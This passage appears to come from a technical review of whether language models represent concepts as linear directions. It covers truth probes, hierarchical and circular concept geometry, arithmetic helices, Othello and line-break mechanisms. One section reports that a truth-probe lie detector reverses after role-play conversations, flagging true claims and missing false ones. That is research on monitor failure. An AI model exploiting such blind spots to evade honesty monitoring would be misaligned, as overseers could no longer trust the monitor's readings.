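The answers counted as correct on the consciousness questions are open to dispute, because they are correct only if the model's denial of experience is true. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, and the reversal was complete on those.

The margin reversed even though Gemma had not written the replies in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues then repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it, and the margin reversed in much the same way. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Adding an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the model criticizes its earlier replies moved the margin a good way back toward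 the correct answers, but it did not become positive.

Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin on related questions, and a story about a conscious language model also named Gemma changed it somewhat more. The comparison is rough, with only two stories and a handful of conversations, but it suggests that an idea's presence in the text affects the margin less than the model appearing to have asserted it.

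The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and largely absent from the 4-billion-parameter version, which may just be worse at using context. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day reversal in Qwen3 14B, which is from a different model family. They could not test that model further because it answered the consciousness questions at chance level even without a preceding conversation.

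### Did the direction change, or what the model represents as true?

The reversal has at least two possible explanations. The direction may have changed its meaning, so that what represented "true" at the start of the conversation represented "false" at the end. In that case, a method that assigns one meaning to each direction, as people usually do with SAE features, would be unreliable in long conversations. Or the direction may have kept its meaning while the model came to represent different statements as true. The probe would then be working properly, and the reversal would not be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

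The results on the general questions support the second reading. The direction probably did not switch from "true" to "false", because the margin reversed only for questions about chakras, the conversation's topic. A switch should also have reversed it for the questions about sound and space.

However, the direction may represent something like "fits what the current speaker would claim" rather than "true". The two coincide in an ordinary chat, where the speaker is a well-informed assistant. This reading would explain why the margin followed the speaker in the scripted argument, and why a story that the model tells as fiction had so little effect. The opposite-day control does not rule it out, because that control trains the probe to ignore one particular instruction to give false answers, and a role that the model takes on gradually may affect activations differently.

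Lampinen and colleagues prefer an explanation of this kind, in which the model plays a role that the conversation suggests. They are reluctant to say that its beliefs have changed. This seems the most plausible account of their results, and it is compatible with a fixed direction that has a fixed meaning. But such a direction would still be unreliable as a lie detector. After the chakra conversation, a monitor that flags statements on the "false" side would miss the false claims and flag the true ones.

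Finding the direction without labels did not help either. Lampinen and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to yes/no questions. Of 100 runs, 70 worked well on general facts at first, but many of those 70 did worse than chance on the same facts after a conversation. Some directions that seem reliable in short prompts can therefore fail in a way that the labeled probe did not.

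Lampinen and colleagues measured the margin after the answer, so that measurement can't establish what caused the answer. To test causation, they ran a separate steering experiment. They found the direction at the token before the answer that best predicted whether the answer was "Yes", and pushed activations along it. With no earlier conversation, this made "Yes" more likely, as expected. After the chakra conversation, the same push made "No" more likely on the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely on the consciousness questions. A researcher who had tested the push only on short prompts, or only after one of the conversations, could not have predicted the other results.

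The chakra result, in which the model responded to the same vector in opposite ways, could mean that the direction's meaning changed, but a fixed meaning could also produce it. Suppose the direction stands for "the true answer is yes", and the model is playing a character who gets every chakra question wrong. Steering along the direction should then lead to more answers of "No". Lampinen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could test it by steering on general factual questions after the chakra conversation. Gemma still answered 95 percent of those correctly, so if the direction has kept its meaning, steering should make "Yes" more likely on them while making "No" more likely on chakra questions.

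## Measurements at one position: hierarchies, clusters and curves

At a single token position, the vectors for related concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal" or the twelve months, form regular arrangements. Researchers disagree about whether these arrangements are evidence for or against single directions. Much of the dispute is about which arrangements would appear anyway, by chance or because of how often words occur together.

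### Nested categories

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived an exact prediction for categories that contain one another. Their theory covers only the last layer, where the model chooses the next token. Each token y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector γ(y), its unembedding, and the model computes

P(y) ∝ exp(λ · γ(y))

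where λ is the final activation.

One can rescale γ and λ in opposite ways without changing the probabilities, as with Yao and colleagues' queries and keys, so angles between unembeddings have no fixed meaning. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with the causal inner product, which makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently of each other, as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes can. In practice they whiten the unembeddings, subtracting their average and rescaling them until they vary equally in every direction.

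Suppose there is an "animal" vector that makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. Adding it to λ must leave the odds of "dog" against "cat" the same, so every animal word must have the same dot product with it. If each vector also has a suitable length, it follows that

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The mammal vector is thus the animal vector plus a refinement perpendicular to it. The animal and mammal vectors are far from perpendicular to each other. If the refinement is as long as the animal vector, they are 45 degrees apart. The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four.

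Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that organizes English words into categories and subcategories. They used 593 noun categories with at least 50 words each in the model's vocabulary, and estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words. The theory predicts that, when scaled, projections onto this vector are 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. The projections were close to 1 for the remaining words in each category and close to 0 for random words. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to 0.

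They also calculated how adding a vector would change the output. On average, moving from "plant" toward "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and lowered the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only 0.06. But the second figure had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds still shifted by a factor of three or more for many word pairs.

### Whether random vectors would do the same

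Golechha and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) that the same results appear where there is no hierarchy to find. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five lists of unrelated words. In an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, one list begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense lists gave perpendicular vectors and simplices too, and so did animal categories when random numbers replaced the model's unembeddings. "Joy" and "sadness" also came out perpendicular, although Golechha and colleagues had expected them to point in opposite directions. (That expectation is debatable, since words for opposite emotions occur in similar contexts.)

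Part of the explanation is that Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, typically with a cosine of about 0.02. Simplices are even easier to get, since any three points not on one line form a triangle.

The result for nested categories takes one more step to derive. Suppose all word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If a parent category has N words, the squared length of its vector is 1/N. Its dot product with the vector of any smaller list drawn from those N words is also 1/N. The difference between the two vectors is therefore perpendicular to the parent's vector, whatever the words mean. Golechha and colleagues' worked example adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, and sums don't have this property. But Park and colleagues' definition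 leads to averages in this case, so the objection still applies.

The published version of Park and colleagues' paper includes controls that address this. In one, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from 0. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial. If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between u − v and v is −0.71, so any unrelated category would have given a cosine far from 0.

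In a more convincing control, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70 percent sample of words for each category, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the cosine fell to about −0.2, roughly what perpendicular word vectors would give (−0.24, for example, if the parent has twice as many words as the child). With the real unembeddings, the cosine stayed near 0. So animal words do share a component, whichever of them are sampled, and lists of unrelated words should fail this test. But the control doesn't show that anything in the model keeps the refinement perpendicular, since in 2,048 dimensions an unrelated refinement would be nearly perpendicular anyway.

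The relation may not hold for concepts other than single words. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) studied mathematical structures such as groups and rings, using activations from texts about them. With Park and colleagues' estimator, the child-minus-parent differences were not perpendicular to the parents. Gangloff also built simpler vectors by averaging the activations from texts about each structure. These vectors reflected how close two structures are in the hierarchy, but not which one includes the other.

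The models nevertheless encoded this information. Gangloff trained a linear probe on statements such as "S₃ is an abelian group", a near miss because S₃ is a group but is not abelian. The probe separated true statements from near misses with a score of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can therefore represent a relation between two concepts even when their vectors do not show it.

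### Geometry from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a simpler reason for the hierarchical pattern. They start from word2vec, an early word-vector method that learns from which words appear near each other. These vectors depend on a table of numbers

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. In Nava and Wyart's fit, M falls by about 70 percent with each extra step between two words in WordNet.

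Nava and Wyart proved that if M depends only on this distance and falls as it grows, the main directions of variation split the hierarchy from coarse to fine. For example, one direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings showed this pattern. Nava and Wyart then computed vectors from the fitted formula alone and repeated Park and colleagues' test, including the separate 70 percent samples. The child-minus-parent differences were again nearly perpendicular to the parents. Even the stronger control therefore can't distinguish a model that needs to change concepts separately from one that has learned how often words occur together.

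Concepts can have nearly perpendicular representations even if they do not occur independently. In simulations described in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), models with enough dimensions tended to learn such representations whether or not the concepts depended on one another.

Whitening may also remove information. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared people's ratings of words on various scales with the words' projections on matching directions. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and declined after whitening. Before whitening, many pairs of directions had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. In the paper's interpretation, these cosines reflect real associations between the scales. If this is right, the causal inner product makes the directions more perpendicular partly by discarding something the model had learned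 about meaning.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that SAE features that are often active together also lie close together in activation space, far more than they would by chance. Features for mathematics and code, for instance, formed a "lobe". This resembles the clusters of related words in Bag-of-Words Superposition. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the usual account of superposition does not explain such patterns, because it allows almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions.

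Distances within a simplex can also carry information. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that distances between languages of the same family reflect how similar the languages are. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), simplices themselves are unsurprising in a model that learns to pick the next token, because earlier theoretical work showed that training a classifier drives its categories toward the corners of a simplex. Clusters and unequal simplices, like the overlapping word directions in small models, are evidence against the geometric claim but not the one-dimensional one.

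### Circles and other curves

Months and years seem to challenge the one-dimensional claim more directly, because their vectors lie along curves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain these curves with the same table M. They found that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the months' table is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table (the patterns from which word2vec builds its coordinates) are sines and cosines. A month at angle θ in the year therefore gets the coordinates

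a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …

The first pair traces a circle and the later pairs add ripples. Co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance, and in that case a₂² is at least a quarter of a₁². The flat circle of months is therefore a projection of a curve that bends through more dimensions. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. A linear probe can still read the year by combining several waves. Karkada and colleagues found that their formulas matched both word2vec vectors and the activations of a large language model.

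The circle of months survived even when the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together, provided the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the season. For example, if "snow" appears near both December and January, it pulls their vectors together even if the two names never share a sentence. The experiments on small models suggested checking whether a shape matches how often its members occur together. This result complicates that check, because word statistics can produce a circle even if its members never occur together.

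In 2025, Alexander Modell, Patrick Rubin-Delanchy and Nick Whiteley proposed that similarity of meaning corresponds to distance along such a curve rather than straight-line distance. On a circle of twelve evenly spaced months, December and June are six steps apart along the curve, but the straight line between them is only 3.9 times as long as the line from December to January. Comparing activations by straight-line distance therefore underestimates how far apart distant months are.

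*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2026) compared several candidate shapes for concepts of time and found that some form circles, while others form lines or clusters.

### Dates and places in Llama 2

An ordinary probe looks for a property that the researcher has fixed in advance, such as the year. The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026) introduced in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, also learns which functions of the year are easiest to read. Given activations x and the matching years z, it looks for a smooth function f, a weight vector w and a constant b that minimize

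Σ (f(z) − w · x − b)² + penalties

The penalties discourage large weights and wiggly functions. The function must also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which rules out the trivial answer f = 0. The probe then finds another function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It uses regression to find the direction in activation space for each function. Together, the functions and directions describe a curve for dates, or a curved sheet for places.

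Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using the titles and creators of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. Modell trained the probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half. The most readable function of the date was almost exactly the year. Modell then rotated the top five functions so that each was close to zero over as much of the period as possible. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.44 on the test data. For places, many of the 32 rotated functions picked out individual states.

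These fits are modest, since more than half of the variance in each rotated date function was not linearly readable from the activations. The cause may be the model's limited knowledge of obscure songs as much as how it stores dates. The method also assumes that the date is independent of everything else in the activation, which is doubtful here because title styles and the mix of songs, films and books change over the decades.

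Modell considers such curves compatible with both superposition and the linear representation hypothesis. The probe would also find a smooth curve from which the decade could be read if the model had a separate direction for each decade and a song from 1959 activated the directions for both the 1950s and the 1960s.

### What a ring of weekdays proves

The days of the week can illustrate what we can conclude from a curve. Suppose each of the seven days has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others. If only one day is active at a time, with strength 1, the squared distance between any two days is the same, so these distances don't reveal the order of the week. Now suppose each day also activates its two neighbors at half strength, so that Tuesday's code is 1 for Tuesday and 0.5 each for Monday and Wednesday.

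| Days apart | Squared distance with one day active | Squared distance with neighbors at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

The days would now lie on a perfect circle in a plot of the first two principal components, which accounts for 81 percent of the variance, even though each day still has one direction and one number.

A ring is therefore compatible with single directions, but those directions can't be perpendicular and also have independent strengths, because then all the distances would be equal. If the directions are perpendicular, the strengths must vary together, so the statistical claim is false for weekdays. Alternatively, the directions of neighboring days may overlap, as those of the months do in Bag-of-Words Superposition. Peng and colleagues' curves of dates and colors, which came from feature strengths alone, fit the first explanation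 better.

But a ring does not confirm that the model uses single directions either, because a model that stores the weekday as an angle in a plane would also produce a ring.

### Activations as sums of curves

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, state the alternative to single directions in a general form:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + p₁ + p₂ + …

The terms with z and d are ordinary concepts, each with a direction and a strength. Each p is a point on a curve or surface, such as a circle of weekdays, and all the parts are nearly perpendicular to one another. Mackey and colleagues call this the weak linear representation hypothesis. It is more specific than the weak form Smith described, because it also says how the model stores the concepts that are not directions. They acknowledge that heavily correlated strengths can bend ordinary directions into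 a "hoop", so in extreme cases the two accounts describe the same set of activations.

In less extreme cases, the accounts disagree about which small changes to an activation are possible. If a concept has its own direction and its strength can vary freely, a small change along that direction gives another activation that the model would produce. If a concept is a circle around the origin, the activation can change only along the circle, at right angles to the line from the origin. The possible small changes at a point make up its tangent space. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the concepts that are directions and leave those that are circles in the remainder, called the normal part.

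Mackey and colleagues checked this on a small network with a 16-dimensional residual stream. The network had learned to add numbers modulo 53, using two circles, and to reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. When they kept only the tangent part of its activations, it reproduced the list almost perfectly but added no better than chance. When they kept only the normal part, it added perfectly but reproduced the list badly.

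The results on language models were mixed. To see what each part contained, Mackey and colleagues used the J-lens, which multiplies an activation by the model's average linear effect on its last layer and reads off the words the result favors. On Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part alone gave better readings than the full activation in five of six sets of tests and equally good ones in the sixth, on poetry. The other two models differed on arithmetic. In OLMo-2 7B, the normal part gave better readings, and in Llama-3.2 3B, both parts gave worse readings than the full activation. This is roughly what one would expect if most concepts are directions but some models store numbers on curves. However, the J-lens is a single linear map, so it may be better at reading content stored as directions.

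The projection alone also can't settle the weekday question. If texts can mention Monday faintly or emphatically, the ring can grow and shrink, and the activations fill the whole plane. An activation at any point can then move away from the origin, so the test would classify the ring as linear even if the model calculates with the angle. Conversely, the test would classify seven separate directions as a curve if their strengths always followed one fixed pattern around the week.

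Texts that raise the strength of Monday without raising that of Tuesday would be better evidence that the two days have their own directions, because such texts cannot exist if the model stores only a position on a circle. If the days do have their own directions, some texts like this should exist, and the richness condition in Peng and colleagues' theory requires them.

Researchers could look for separate directions for the days of the week using texts that leave open which of two days is meant. On a flat circle, the vectors for Monday and Thursday add up to a short vector pointing midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday add up to a longer one pointing the same way, so a later layer could distinguish the two pairs only by the length of the vector. With seven separate directions, the two sums point in clearly different directions, even if each day partly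 activates its neighbors. If a linear probe could reliably identify the two possible days regardless of the vector's length, that would count strongly against a flat circle. Researchers would still have to change the activations to find out whether later layers use the separate days or only the angle.

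## Interventions: whether models compute with directions or curves

A model may arrange concepts in a regular shape without using it. GPT-2, for example, arranges the days of the week in a circle but doesn't use the circle for calendar arithmetic. When Engels, Michaud and colleagues gave it 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, it answered only 8 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

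Researchers test what a model uses by changing its activations during a run and observing the output. Ablation removes part of an activation to test whether the model needs it. Patching replaces part of an activation with the matching part from a run on another text, to test whether that part is enough to carry the other text's information. Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation. All three can show that a region of activation space matters, but they reveal less about how information is encoded there. If a patch makes a model treat Monday as Thursday, the model may store the day as an angle or as seven overlapping directions in the same region.

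### Steering with one feature

The best-known evidence that models compute with directions is the Golden Gate Bridge feature of 2024. When Templeton and colleagues raised its strength, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote more about the bridge. They ran this test because a feature can respond to a concept without affecting the model's behavior. They also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether their features capture the model's own computations.

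Successful steering shows that a direction influences the output in the expected way, but not that the model stores the concept as one number along that direction. Suppose a model stores the weekday as an angle on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154. Adding three times the Monday vector to a Thursday activation moves it to 12 degrees, closer to Monday than to any other day. The steering works even though the model has no separate Monday feature.

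Steering results can also depend on context, as when the same push had opposite effects before and after the chakra conversation. A single direction may not be the best tool even for steering. In most of the settings tested in *From Directions to Regions* (2026), steering with the centers of local groups of activations worked better than steering with SAE features or differences between averages.

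### The Othello board

A stronger case for directions comes from a small network trained on Othello, a game in which each move can turn over the opponent's pieces. Trained only on lists of legal moves, the network learned to predict which moves were legal next. In the original experiment, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), non-linear probes could recover the board state from the activations but linear probes did poorly, which looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

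The earlier linear probes were trained to detect the wrong concept. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes read the board almost perfectly when they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

The gap arises because a piece's color depends on the product of two values. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The piece is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A network can store both m and t along directions, but no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself, so its success doesn't show that the network represents pieces as black or white.

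Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these directions. To turn over a piece, they added the "mine" direction for its square to the activations at each layer and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.72 without the edit. An earlier method, which adjusted the activations step by step using a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a piece reduced the average to 0.02.

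Predicting legal moves is all this network does, so the test covers an unusually large share of its behavior. But the board directions don't explain everything. From about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often computes the right moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also use simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Their edits still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network still uses the board directions along with whatever else it has learned. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board's layout.

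The Othello result is a good reason not to treat a failed linear probe as evidence of a non-linear representation. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can always propose that a concept nobody has thought of yet would have been linear. A convincing counterexample therefore has to identify how the model stores the information and show by intervention that the model uses it.

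### Weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues tried to provide such a counterexample. They first needed a definition that would separate a concept with several dimensions from a bundle of one-dimensional ones. On their definition, a feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent. Their example is a place's latitude and longitude.
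- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and in one of them b is always zero. Their example is a dog's breed, with one direction for each breed.

A feature that no rotation and shift can split in this way is irreducible. Real activations never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie in a thin band around a line or plane. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. A circle has both, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and a thin band covers only a small part of the circle.

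They searched for such features by grouping SAE directions that lie close together. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, twentieth-century years and months all formed circles, and ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a combination of the two indices.

The indices have a weakness here. Engels and colleagues computed them on two-dimensional projections, where the weekdays can look irreducible even if they look reducible in seven dimensions. If the seven days form a regular heptagon in a plane, a thin band can contain at most two of them, or 29 percent. But the heptagon may be the projection of seven separate directions, as in the earlier example where each day also activates its neighbors at half strength. A flat region in the full space can then contain six of the seven days, or 86 percent.

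The interventions are better evidence. Engels and colleagues ran them on two larger models that can do the arithmetic at least sometimes. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. The researchers trained a probe to find the circle within the top five principal components of the activation at the day or month. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

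This result counts against one version of the single-direction view, in which the model has seven perpendicular directions, one for each day, and only one is active at a time. In that case, the plane of the circle would contain only two of the six dimensions in which the days differ, and a patch confined to that plane would make, on average, only a third of the change from the old day to the new one. Its effect should have been clearly weaker than that of replacing everything, unless later layers compensated.

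It does not rule out seven overlapping directions within the plane. Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended on the angle. They took this to mean that the model encodes the day as an angle, but later layers would produce the same wedge-shaped pattern if they picked whichever of seven directions has the largest dot product with the activation. Moving the activation twice as far from the center doubles all seven dot products, so the same direction still has the largest.

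There is some evidence that the circle of weekdays is continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies nearer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does. This is consistent with the model representing the day as an angle, though a mixture of Monday and Sunday features would also explain it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) both found that moving activations along a curve changes the output in a more orderly way than moving them in a straight line.

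These results cover two kinds of question, each asked in a single wording. Engels and colleagues also say it is unclear why they didn't find more features of this kind that people can interpret.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers give a more detailed picture of how a model might calculate with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that each model represents a number a by nine quantities, each multiplied by its own fixed vector:

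a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places the number on a line, and each pair places it on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. On the circle with T = 10, 37 is seven tenths of the way around, as are 7 and 87, so this circle encodes the last digit. Adding 25 rotates the point by five tenths of a turn, which moves it to two tenths of the way around, the correct position for 62.

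Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting the nine vectors to a model's activations, then patching the model by replacing a number's real activation with the fitted version. The table shows how much each patch raised GPT-J's score for the answer that matches the patched number, at the layer where the patch worked best. The comparison uses nine principal components because the helix has nine dimensions.

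| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix preserved most of the information needed for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But the principal components did better than the helix on three of the six tasks, which suggests the model also stores numbers in some other way.

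A model might use circles instead of a line because adding on a line is error-prone. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For answers up to 100, this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 percent of the time. Adjacent numbers on the line are so close that small errors can change the answer, whereas the circle for the last digit has only ten positions to tell apart.

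The helix fits the literal additive formula, because it is a sum of nine fixed vectors in varying amounts. But the amounts are not independent, since the cosine and sine of the same angle determine each other up to sign. The patching is also compatible with ten separate features, one for each possible last digit. Their directions could overlap so much that together they span only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

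Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that some layers receive the helices for a and b and that later layers use a helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the rotation in between, which is the largest gap in their evidence. The fit was also weaker in Llama. The experiments cover only one kind of problem in one format, and they tested patches on problems that the model already solved.

### Month questions without the month circle

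In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) changed the interpretation of the weekday and month circles by studying a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked, for example, what month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it has a circle of months and could have found the answer by rotating half a turn.

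They located the addition in layer 18, at the last token of the question. A probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer there, and the circle appeared only in layers 22 to 25. They then patched activations between different kinds of problem. Patching from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". Patching from a question about six months after August into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Across all the month questions, patching into an addition problem produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time. The model often had the right sum even when it gave the wrong month.

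The model still computes with circles here, but they are the circles for the digits of ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer's main processing block. When they switched these neurons off, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the other neurons in the block instead lowered it only to 86 percent. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by an amount that depends on the two numbers. For each period, the vectors from several neurons add up to one that points to the correct place on the circle. Both descriptions are therefore true at this level of detail, since each neuron writes along a direction and their combined output represents an angle.

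These findings are compatible with the earlier patching results. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the word for the day or month, before the addition. Moving August to May's position could change the answer as they observed by making the model add 5 instead of 8, even if the model never rotates anything on the circle. Their experiment therefore shows that the model uses the circle to identify the month, but not that it does the addition there. Feucht and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other models, and they did not test questions that count backward.

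Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained the same Llama model to make its digit circles more regular, without ever rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on month questions, including offsets of up to 95 months, rose from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, compared with 71.9 percent after ordinary training on the correct answers. When they patched only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose just one point, to 37.3 percent, while patching the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. The training had therefore raised accuracy mostly by changing something other than the circles. It may have improved the conversion from sums to months, since the original model often had the right sum already.

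### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of a model using a curve. It studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many documents have a maximum line width, and a model that continues one must predict where each line ends. Because the model receives text as tokens rather than characters, it has to compute how many characters the current line contains.

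The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe could still read the count with an R² of 0.985, a result that on its own might suggest a single direction. Ten features from a method related to the SAE cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

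The curve matters because attention heads compare the count with the line width by taking a dot product. If both quantities were amounts along one direction, the dot product would multiply them, so a count of 45 would score 2,250 against a width of 50 and 4,500 against a width of 100. The score would be higher when the end of the line was further away. With points on a circle, the dot product depends on the difference between their angles and is largest when the angles match. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the match comes a few characters before the limit. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. The model then compares this estimate with the length of the next word, and nearly perpendicular directions are enough for this comparison.

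Two interventions support the account. Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, so the model seems to use these dimensions mainly to predict line breaks. In the second test, a sentence had reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the activation in those six dimensions alone with the average for a different character count was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

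Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict an error. The heads that attend to the previous line break sometimes attend to the symbol "@@" instead, because it marks a starting point in records of code changes. As predicted, inserting "@@" in ordinary text disrupted the model's line breaks. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

They see the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and say either can describe the count fully, apart from reconstruction error. They argue for the curve because it is simpler, since a rotation replaces a long list of interactions between features. They call the added complexity of the longer description a "complexity tax". In practice they still needed the features, because an attempt to find the mechanism with only probes and patching had failed.

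This case is evidence against a single direction for the character count and against independent features, since neighboring features are regularly active together, but not against a set of overlapping directions. It covers a small part of what Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The substitution used one sentence, and Gurnee and colleagues did not study documents whose line width varies or words made of several tokens. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing "aluminum", they relied on features alone.

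### Position stored as magnitude

The clearest failure of directions comes from outside transformers. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. These networks read one token at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a single vector. Even the smallest network, with a vector of 48 numbers, repeated 95 percent of sequences perfectly.

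The small networks store the order of the tokens by size. In a simplified version, tokens A, B and C have perpendicular vectors a, b and c. The network multiplies the first token's vector by 1, the second's by 0.1 and the third's by 0.01. It stores the sequence A, B, C as

a + 0.1b + 0.01c

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest amount, which is A. It then receives A as its next input and subtracts a from the vector, which leaves B as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

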